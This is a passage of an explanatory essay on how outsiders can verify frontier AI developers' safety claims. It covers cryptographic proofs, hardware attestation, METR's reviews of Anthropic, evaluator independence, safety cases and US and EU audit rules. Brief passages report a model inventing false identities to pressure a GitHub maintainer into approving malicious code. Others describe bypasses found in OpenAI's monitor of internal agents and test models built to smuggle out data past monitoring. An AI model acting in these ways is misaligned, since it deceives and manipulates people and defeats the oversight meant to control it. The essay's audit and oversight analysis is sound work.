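*Sable*'s proofs are not zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal more than the fact being proved. After about 19,000 of them, an observer could work out the weights, so *Sable* is unsuitable for a company that keeps its weights secret. It also can't prove calculations done in the usual way, where rounding can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the computer is handling. Solberg replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, and this version's most likely next token matches the original's 86.3% of the time. If an auditor had tested only the original, a valid proof would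 show that customers were using a model she had not tested, so she would have to audit the whole-number version.

According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and works on a model that uses about 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. It takes about nine seconds on average to process 1,024 tokens, but by default each proof checks only the token that follows them. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports proofs that also hide the weights and don't require providers to change how they serve their models.

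A provider would need to prove only a sample of its answers. Suppose it commits to all its answers, and an auditor then picks one in 1,000 at random for it to prove. If each proof took 50 times as much computation as the original answer, the proofs would add about 5% to the provider's total computation. If 3,000 proofs all checked out, the auditor could say with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that fewer than one answer in 1,000 came from something other than the committed model. The provider must commit to its answers before it learns which ones the auditor will pick, or it could use the committed model only for those.

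Proofs can also cover how a company made a model. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes a method in which the developer publishes hashes of the training data and the final weights, then proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then request any calculation on the data and weights, such as a check for whether certain test questions were in the training data. The developer returns the result with a proof that it is correct. The auditor learns the model's architecture but not its data or weights. The method does not protect against tampering with the data before training.

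Proving training is much harder than proving inference, because training involves far more computation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for a 512-token challenge, on models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. At the slower rate, covering a trillion tokens of training data would take about 8,000 years on the same hardware. For now, a proof could realistically cover only samples of a large training run.

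### Trusted hardware

Special hardware can provide similar evidence at much lower cost. Some processors have a sealed area that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The processor calculates a hash of the software and weights loaded there and signs it with a key from the manufacturer, a step called attestation. Anyone can then compare the signed hash with the one in the auditor's report.

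Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The sealed area reduced output by 15% when the model handled one request at a time, but by only 3% when it handled 64 at once, which is closer to how a busy service works. In exchange for this speed, customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer. They also need to be able to inspect the software, since a hash of secret code only shows that the code has not changed.

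*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes "attestable audits", which run safety benchmarks inside the sealed area. Outsiders can then confirm which model was tested and that nobody altered the results. If the public service later attests to the same hash, customers know they are using the tested model. The hash should cover the system prompt and filters as well as the weights, or a company could remove those safeguards without changing the hash.

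### What such proofs leave open

Cryptographers have also developed ways to prove, without revealing the data, that a program followed a differentially private procedure. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere and colleagues note that these proofs show that the program matches the intended algorithm, but not that the algorithm provides the privacy guarantee its developers claim.

Whether a proof would have exposed the mistakes described earlier depends on the claim being proved. Nobody could have proved that the backpropagation clipping code followed the published algorithm, because it didn't, but someone could have proved that the computer ran the code as written. For DP-SGD programs that divide by the expected batch size, even a proof that the program followed the published algorithm would have missed the leak, because the leak is in the algorithm.

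A proof that an answer came from the audited weights does not show whether the audit was any good. Such proofs are most useful for process claims. For example, Anthropic claims that its safety checks run on every user request, and a proof for each request that the checks ran would establish this.

### When a conclusion should expire

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with a list of the assumptions it depends on, and to expire automatically when an important one no longer holds. They propose periodic in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, with extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents. They also propose automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as the behaviour of the publicly available service.

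If every change cancelled every conclusion, audits of a frontier company would almost always be out of date. It makes more sense to cancel only the conclusions that a change affects:

| What changes | What should lapse | What can stand |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, through further training | Findings about what the model can do and how often it fails | Findings about how the company responds to incidents |
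| The system prompt or filters | Findings about whether the safeguards work | Findings about what the model can do without safeguards |
| The tools the model can use | Failure rates, and findings that the model cannot do something | Evidence of what it could already do |
| Quantization or serving software | Estimates of rare failures, until a partial retest agrees with them | Findings with a wide margin of safety |
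| The people who use it, or what they use it for | Failure rates in ordinary use | Attacks that have already succeeded |
| The best known way to draw out a model's abilities | Findings that the model cannot do something | Findings about whether the company kept its commitments |

The auditor should write these conditions into her report, because a company that has just changed its model benefits from calling the change minor. She can also set a numerical trigger. For a model that scored 30% on tasks where 50% would be dangerous, she might say that her conclusion no longer holds if a short retest after any update gives a score above 35%.

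Attestation would let customers detect when the weights or filters no longer match those described in the audit report. It would not help when someone finds a better way to draw out a model's abilities, because the model and its hash stay the same. Findings that a model cannot do something therefore also need an expiry date, after which an auditor repeats the tests with the best methods then available.

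## What outside reviews of frontier developers have found

An outside review can refute a developer's claim, confirm that the developer took a stated step, put a bound on some quantity, or offer a judgement. METR's reviews of Anthropic, among the most detailed of 2026, mostly offer judgements. Readers can check the grounds for some of these but have to take METR's word for others.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

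From August 12 to October 29, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's own list, which also includes forecasts for a future model. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

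This access had limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Still, METR had far more access than it did for its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out on September 1. For that evaluation, METR (2026) relied mainly on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

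The main measurement in the longer assessment uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR could include models that Anthropic never released, dating each from the day most employees could use it. Mowshowitz points out that with only the released models, one could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at the old rate. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend, and no outsider could have included them without Anthropic's help.

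The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and according to Brinsa, METR said that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The benchmark evidence is therefore weak as a lower bound, since a figure of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

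Most of the team nonetheless judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They relied partly on non-public evidence. Their estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is even more subjective. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but one researcher at Anthropic thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who writes code for an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the result.

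News reports made the finding sound broader than it was. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", but METR's judgement was about well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the answer is right. Nobody knows how much progress on those tasks carries over to more open-ended work.

### Just under two

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company was less certain in the private version that METR read. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator. It suggested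 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR did not refute the statement, since 1.97 is below 2 and Anthropic had some reason to think the true figure was lower still. But a reader of the public version could not tell whether the company meant 1.2 or 1.97, or that it thought the true figure might be above 2. METR's criticism is a judgement about what readers needed to know, and it has a solid basis because anyone with both versions could compare them. Testing a model would not have revealed the difference between the two versions.

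Anthropic's safety framework includes an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agree that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but think it "plausible that they had crossed" the threshold by then. Cotra, who works at METR, went further in November, when, as quoted by Mowshowitz, she said that from her reading of the new assessment and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seems to have been crossed already. These are also judgements, and "dramatic" is vague enough that they could easily differ.

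### What Anthropic held back

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the research from accelerating further over the next year. This is one of the assessment's most worrying conclusions, but readers can hardly evaluate it without knowing where METR looked, and Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks. It also redacted forecasts, estimates of algorithmic progress and key intermediate measures.

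Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. AI was speeding up the company's research, he wrote, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". According to Brinsa, he accepted that the redactions made the assessment harder to verify, but defended them, saying the details had commercial value and might help rival labs speed up. METR reported this reasoning without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

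Redaction mattered less earlier in the year, when METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR reported that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That assessment may have depended less on information that would help a competitor.

Anthropic also narrowed the November assessment while METR was working on it. METR had planned to check how the company divides its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check before METR had reached any conclusion. METR could probably have used company records to answer that question much more directly than the question of how much AI speeds up research. METR disclosed the change, so readers at least know that nobody has checked how the computing power is divided.

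### A true conclusion with poor support

METR was more critical of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of how employees used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing of questions. It also refuted a very small claim by finding that Anthropic's summary counted one missing answer as a negative one.

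METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, and would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported using it to automate research in any of them. The lack of reports matters less if people who had done so would have kept it quiet. A university lab would probably have announced it, but a company protecting a commercial advantage might not have.

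METR's agreement with Anthropic's claim is a judgement, and METR presented it well by separating whether the claim was true from whether Anthropic had shown it to be true. A review that said only "we agree" would have left out most of what METR had learned.

METR also published two versions of this review, one of the report as METR first received it and one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions. It recommends reading the first. In March, METR (2026) had likewise reviewed two versions of a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. This practice is useful because a company could otherwise correct every fault its auditor pointed out, then publish a review that mentions none of them.

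Readers also need to know how much work went into a review. In their October review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment, Jurkovic and colleagues describe their work as "relatively lightweight". They made minor changes after Anthropic commented on the text, but say that none of their conclusions changed. Their agreement or disagreement with a claim should count for less than it would if they had spent eleven weeks conducting interviews and examining internal data.

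### When investigators find no harm

During one of the UK AI Security Institute's own tests, Claude Mythos 5 invented false identities to pressure a real person who maintains software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, into approving malicious code. Anthropic disclosed the incident, and the institute had to report on it. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the institute says its investigations "have not evidenced real-world harm".

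That wording means that investigators looked for harm and found none, which is weaker than saying that none occurred. How much the result tells us depends on whether they would have noticed harm if there had been any. If the maintainer had approved the code, the project's history would probably show it, so the institute could check for that fairly reliably. It would be harder to find out whether anyone had copied the code elsewhere. The result also depends on what counts as harm, since a real person did come under pressure from fictitious people. And because the incident happened during the institute's own test, the institute had an interest in finding no harm, even though it is a public body with nothing to sell.

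METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, got a more definite result at OpenAI. In a three-week exercise, they found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, as it existed on and before July 21. A working bypass disproves any claim that a monitor catches everything, no matter who finds it or why, but it does not show how many others remain. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected production, a process claim that METR has not verified.

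### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

Stephen Casper argued in 2024 that auditors need more than black-box access, and has since studied what happens after they report a problem. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), he and three colleagues collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.

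The researchers narrowed these to adverse findings, meaning those that were empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might point to a credible safety hazard. They used the developers' own published safety frameworks to decide what counted as a hazard, which makes it harder for companies to complain that critics invented the standard. Of the 211 findings that remained, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

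The researchers then looked for a "specific and proportionate" response to each of the 179 findings. A response counted only if the company had taken a specific measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and had documented it publicly with explicit attribution. They found no such response to 154 of the findings (86%).

The coding rules count a company as not having responded if it fixed a problem quietly or announced a fix without the required attribution, so this figure does not measure the share of dangers that companies ignored. There can be good reasons for either choice. A detailed description of a fix may help attackers, and the company's own staff may have found the same problem first. If a finding concerns a model that the company has already withdrawn, there may be nothing to fix.

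The other 25 findings, 14% of the total, are therefore better understood as a lower bound on how often companies acted. If companies had quietly fixed half of the remaining 154 problems, the true share would be 57%, but the researchers would still have counted 14%. Even the lower bound assumes that companies describe their fixes truthfully, because a public statement, such as OpenAI's account of its patches, does not prove that a fix works.

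Casper and his colleagues conclude that there is "limited public evidence" that developers consistently respond to outside findings in ways that others can attribute and verify. This is a serious criticism even if companies fixed many of the problems, because a customer who reads about a dangerous flaw usually cannot tell from the public record whether the company did anything about it, and the next evaluator may not know what to retest.

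Governments responded publicly somewhat more often. The researchers documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action. These figures also do not show how often evaluators find problems. The other 909 findings were not all clean results, since the researchers also classed a finding as non-adverse if it did not concern an identifiable model or developer.

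### Who pays the evaluators

METR relies mainly on donations from foundations and individuals. It also receives funding from the AI Security Institute and a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it does use what it calls "significant free tokens" from the companies, meaning free use of their models. Anthropic supplied some for the November assessment, and METR used them mostly to analyse data.

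In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges answers no, partly because tokens are worth money and are the main thing these companies sell. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties this close would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has only about 35 employees to check a company with thousands, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

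Gyges also traces some of METR's funding back to investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, gave money to RAND, a research organisation. A RAND programme later gave METR ten million dollars. Gyges suspects there was an unspoken understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits having no proof.

The objection about staff numbers matters less for a small team studying one question than for anyone trying to oversee a whole company. Anthropic's power to end the arrangement is a more serious problem. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access, and paying for its own tokens would not change that. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that needs the company's permission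 to do its work arguably falls short of that standard, however it is funded.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Some White House officials and AI executives also think existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. For example, one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended.

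AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models. They have a point, since few other people know where to look for problems, but these ties make disclosure more important. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a job with the company, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

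Other possible reviewers have interests of their own. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for paying clients. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. A rival would look hard for faults but might exaggerate them. No company would willingly show a rival the kind of data that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

The two main suspicions about METR are that friendship with Anthropic's staff makes it lenient and that membership of a movement that fears AI makes it alarmist. The finding that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research does little to show which is the greater danger, because it fits both the movement's fears and Amodei's own statements. He had already called for a slowdown in September, partly because AI was increasingly building its successors. METR's criticism of the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" is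 better evidence of independence from Anthropic, because the company had little to gain from it.

An evaluator's loyalties matter most when readers cannot check the evidence. The miscounted survey answer was wrong regardless of whether the person who noticed it was friendly or hostile to the company. But readers cannot repeat METR's reasoning about the estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration without the redacted evidence. The more Anthropic redacts, the more it matters who METR's staff are and whom they know.

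## Who has to prove what

After an auditor finds nothing wrong, customers and governments still have to decide whether to rely on the developer's claim. They could rely on it until somebody refutes it, or wait until the developer has supported it. This choice matters because testing cannot confirm a worst-case claim and auditors miss many flaws, so most claims end up neither refuted nor confirmed. Customers and governments would rely on those claims under the first default but not under the second. If tests were perfect, the two defaults would give the same result, because auditors would catch every false claim.

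### What each default rewards

If claims stand until someone refutes them, a company with a false claim benefits from a weak audit. It can weaken the audit without lying, by allowing two weeks instead of two months or by letting the auditor query the model but not talk to staff. Even a company that believes its claim gains little by paying for a better audit. Companies also benefit from making vague claims, which are harder to refute. Apple's 2016 announcement about differential privacy gave no value for ε, so researchers who worked it out had no stated figure to refute.

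The incentives change if the developer has to support the claim first. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a claim is false, and will let others rely on it only when that chance is below 5%. A clean result from an audit that catches 10% of false claims lowers the chance only to 18%. To get below 5%, the audit would have to catch at least 79% of false claims, even if it never raised a false alarm. The developer would then want to show that its auditors are good at catching false claims. It could have them search for planted flaws, and if they found all 13 of 13 different flaws, the regulator could be 95% confident that they catch at least 79% of flaws of that kind. Giving auditors wider access would help the developer because a clean result would be stronger evidence that the claim is true.

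A company that must prove its safety claims would still prefer a lenient auditor, because it needs to pass the audit. Shifting the burden of proof therefore does not remove the need for rules about who chooses and pays the auditor.

How small the chance of error should be depends on the stakes. If relying on a true claim brings a benefit B, relying on a false one causes a loss L, and p is the chance that the claim is false, then reliance pays on average when

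p < B / (B + L)

When the loss from relying on a false claim is as large as the benefit from relying on a true one, the claim only has to be more likely true than false. When the loss is 1,000 times the benefit, the chance that the claim is false has to be below about 0.1%. A claim that a chatbot rarely gets a shop's opening hours wrong can therefore reasonably stand until someone refutes it, while a claim that a model cannot help anyone make a weapon probably needs support first. A regulator who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a claim is false could get down to 0.1% only with an audit that catches 99.6% of false claims. Nobody has shown that any AI audit comes close to that, so for the most dangerous systems the developer would need to offer something besides a clean audit.

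### How differential privacy divides the work

In differential privacy, a developer who claims an ε of 0.21 publishes a proof that anyone can check, and auditors then try to break the implementation. The proof still supports the claim if an attack fails, so a weak audit does limited damage. If an attack succeeds, the developer has to repair the program, as Stevens and colleagues began to do with backpropagation clipping, or withdraw the claim.

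This arrangement makes sense because the designers know why their method should work and can write the argument down, while outsiders have no reason to overlook its faults. It also requires the designers to state their claim precisely, because nobody can prove a theorem about a term as vague as "strong privacy".

Even here, the claimant has to prove only that the algorithm is correct. Users mostly trust the code until someone finds a bug, as Cebere and colleagues did in most of the libraries they tested. Privacy researchers have thus tried both requiring proof and trusting without it, and the code they trusted without proof turned out to be much less reliable than the algorithms.

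### Arguments in place of proofs

A developer can use a safety case to set out its argument that a frontier model is safe and let others challenge it, even without a mathematical proof. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear sites, and they extended the requirement to offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain why the risks are acceptable, and the regulator looks for flaws in the explanation.

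*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments that an AI developer could make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. The argument from inability is the simplest. A developer would have to show that the model fails certain tasks, that nobody could cause the harm without completing those tasks, that the testers got the best performance they could from the model, and that later tools or techniques will not enable it to complete the tasks. If any of these claims is wrong, the conclusion does not follow, so an auditor knows which claims to examine.

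*Affirmative Safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes making such arguments compulsory for high-risk systems. A regulator would set the acceptable level of risk, and the developer would have to show that its activities keep risk below that level. The evidence would cover the model's behaviour, internal workings and training, as well as practices such as information security and emergency planning. It matters that a regulator sets the threshold, because a company that sets its own can choose one it expects to meet.

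Researchers have since tried to write parts of these arguments. In *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case*, Korbak, Clymer and colleagues (2025) imagine a company that uses an AI agent internally and wants to show that the agent will not smuggle out sensitive data. Testers build models that try to do so and measure how often the company's monitoring stops them. The argument depends on three claims: that the testers' models were as good at stealing data as the real agent could be, that the monitoring works at least as well in real use, and that the company has allowed enough margin in its forecast. The first claim raises the elicitation problem again, but a reader who doubts the conclusion can at least say which claim she rejects.

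Anthropic's risk reports partly do this. METR accepted the February report's conclusion about automated research but found it poorly supported. The report therefore passes if claims stand until someone refutes them, but fails if the developer has to support them first, even though its conclusion was probably true. Anthropic could have fixed this with fairly little effort, since METR found better evidence elsewhere.

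The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case, finished the year before the fire, should have identified the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. An independent adviser had endorsed the safety case. The company that writes a safety case wants to reach a particular conclusion, and a long, orderly document can make a weak argument look thorough. One remedy is to pay a separate team to write the strongest case that the system is dangerous, and have the regulator read both.

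Ryan Greenblatt (2025), an AI safety researcher, raises a more practical doubt in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short*. He thinks companies racing to build very powerful AI probably couldn't produce a convincing safety argument in time, and wouldn't stop on their own without one. This is a criticism of relying on companies to stop voluntarily. A law could make them wait, but only if the government were willing to enforce it against firms it may also see as national assets.

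### Mathematical guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach much closer to the proofs of differential privacy, which would need three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in that world model. The proof could allow for uncertainty by showing only that the probability of harm is below some limit.

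Differential privacy already has simple versions of all three. The specification is the inequality with ε and δ, the world model is a description of how the algorithm uses randomness, and the verifier is a mathematician who proves that the algorithm satisfies the inequality. This works because everything that matters happens inside a short program. For a chatbot that answers questions about biology, the world model would have to include what people do with the answers, and the specification would have to separate dangerous help from ordinary teaching. Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody has models of the physical world complete and accurate enough to support strong guarantees of this kind.

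The idea is more promising for narrow tasks. If an AI system controls a power grid, engineers have good equations for the grid, and a checker could reject any action that might overload a line. The checker can do this without analyzing the AI system. Even if AI makes the proofs easy to produce, people still have to decide whether the model and the specification are right, and errors there can be hard to see. Many DP-SGD programs, for example, shuffle their data into batches but report an ε from a correct theorem that assumes batches are chosen by coin flip.

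### Objections to putting the burden on developers

Who has the burden of proof is a separate question from how strong the proof must be. In most civil lawsuits, the person who sues has the burden but only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. A regulator could similarly ask a developer to show that a skilled attacker would need a month to get past a safeguard, which testers can at least estimate. Some people object that nobody can prove an AI model safe, so demanding proof amounts to a ban. This objection is much stronger for catastrophes, where tests cannot establish low enough failure rates and a strict standard might keep the most capable models off the market. Nuclear engineers had the same problem with software, and added separate safety mechanisms instead of banning it. A developer who cannot support a claim might likewise be allowed to release the model to fewer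 people or without certain tools.

Another objection is that the delay would do more harm than it prevents. If a model could help doctors catch a disease earlier, every month of extra testing harms patients. Those patients are much harder to identify than the victims of a bad release, so regulators tend to be too cautious. This is a good reason to require evidence in advance only for claims about severe harm, and to let developers gather evidence through small releases. It is a weaker reason to skip that evidence for a model that might help someone start an epidemic, because no later correction would undo the damage.

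Large companies can also afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones, so lawmakers usually exempt small developers. Illinois's new law requires audits only for companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and a $5 million audit would cost such a company less than 1% of its revenue. But a company with little revenue and wealthy investors could train an equally dangerous model without having to be audited. A threshold based on spending would cover that company, but it would also cover some that have not yet sold anything.

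### Medicines and lawsuits

In drug approval, the burden of proof is on the seller. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about 100 people in the United States, and its maker had not been required to test whether it was poisonous. The next year Congress passed a law that made companies show regulators that new drugs were safe, and in 1962 it made them show that the drugs worked too. The company still pays for the trials and usually runs them. But it has to give the regulator the data, including the results of trials that went badly, so it can't present only the favorable ones.

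AI developers could adopt that rule without adopting the rest. Drug trials work well partly because the product stays the same and the seller names the disease and the dose. A frontier company may change its model or filters every few weeks, so an approval would soon be out of date, and it sells the model for almost any use.

The closest proposal for AI comes from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. In July he suggested an American standards body, similar to the one that oversees stockbrokers, to test advanced models. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), testing would be voluntary at first and might later become a condition of release in the US. Hassabis cited emergency restrictions the government had recently placed on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as evidence that companies need a more predictable procedure.

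Under liability, a company is free to sell its product but has to pay if someone gets hurt and the victim can prove the case. Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that lawsuits have the advantage over advance rules when companies know more than regulators about how to prevent harm, and that lawsuits cost little when accidents are rare. Advance rules have the advantage when a company couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, or when victims would struggle to work out whom to sue.

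AI developers know more than regulators, which favours liability over regulation. But a pandemic could cost far more than any company is worth, and investigators might never learn that a chatbot had helped to start it. Liability therefore seems adequate for bad tax advice but not for catastrophes. Liability and regulation can also work together, as they do for medicines, and a court might be harder on a company that ignored its auditor's warnings.

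### What auditors certify under current rules

Most American rules now require companies to publish what they plan to do about catastrophic risks, and a few require someone else to check that they did it. An auditor can certify that a company followed its plan without knowing whether the plan is any good.

| Rule | Outside check | What the check covers |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit from 2028 | Compliance with the law, including the company's own framework |
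| California SB 53 | None required | Nothing |
| New York RAISE Act | None required | Nothing |
| EU code of practice | Outside tests of the model, with exceptions | The model's risks |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill): annual audit | Annual audit | Compliance with the company's own framework |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill): verification | Continuing review by a licensed organisation | Whether the company reduces catastrophic risk enough |
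| White House accord (voluntary) | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026 | Whether the company's controls work |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | None required | Nothing until the agency investigates |

Illinois has gone furthest among the states. Its governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July after the House passed it 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The act requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company sets danger thresholds and applies safeguards, but the law does not set the thresholds itself. An auditor then reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any important departures, and assesses its internal controls.

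The conditions for the audit are fairly strong. The auditor must see all the material she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company published, though the company can make her read it on its premises and restrict note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. Her report must explain her methods and what information she reviewed. These rules should produce good evidence about process claims, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised in its framework before a release, but the law does not require her to assess whether those tests were adequate.

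Illinois also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. A company that wrongly but reasonably called its model safe would not have broken this rule. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. The company must supply evidence about its procedures, but only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and the state has to prove that a safety claim was false or misleading.

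California and New York also require frameworks and reports from large developers, but neither requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the power to check what they say. This could work well if the state hires people who can check the claims. Until then, claims mostly stand unless a journalist, an employee or a researcher refutes them. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the Illinois audit as part of a wider move towards making companies show that their processes work as intended.

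The European Union puts more of the burden on developers. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks, and the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers a voluntary way to show that they have done so. A company that signs the code's safety chapter has to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model explaining why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. It also has to let qualified outsiders test the model itself for dangers, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find suitable testers. But the company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk and can release the model without waiting for the office's approval.

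The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can act against deceptive claims in any industry. Its 1984 policy on advertising requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The agency therefore doesn't have to show that a product is dangerous, only that the company lacked the evidence it should have had. If this rule were applied to AI, the developer would have to gather the evidence, but the government would still have to prove its case in court. The rule works much better for a claim that a filter blocks 99% of attacks than for a claim that risk is "low". A company might also argue that a technical report on a model isn't advertising.

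### Checking the plan as well as the paperwork

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the only American measure among these that would have outsiders judge whether a company's precautions are good enough. One representative from each party introduced it in July, and it went to committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports parts of it.

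The bill contains two checks. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own framework, much as in Illinois. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. This organisation would assess the framework itself and the company's governance, monitoring and safeguards. It would report at least every six months, and within seven days if it decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held.

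The bill requires these verifiers to assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This addresses the complaint that regulators ignore benefits, but it sets no upper limit on the risk. Suppose a model would bring $500 billion in benefits but had a 10% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model could pass, even though the people harmed might never have used it.

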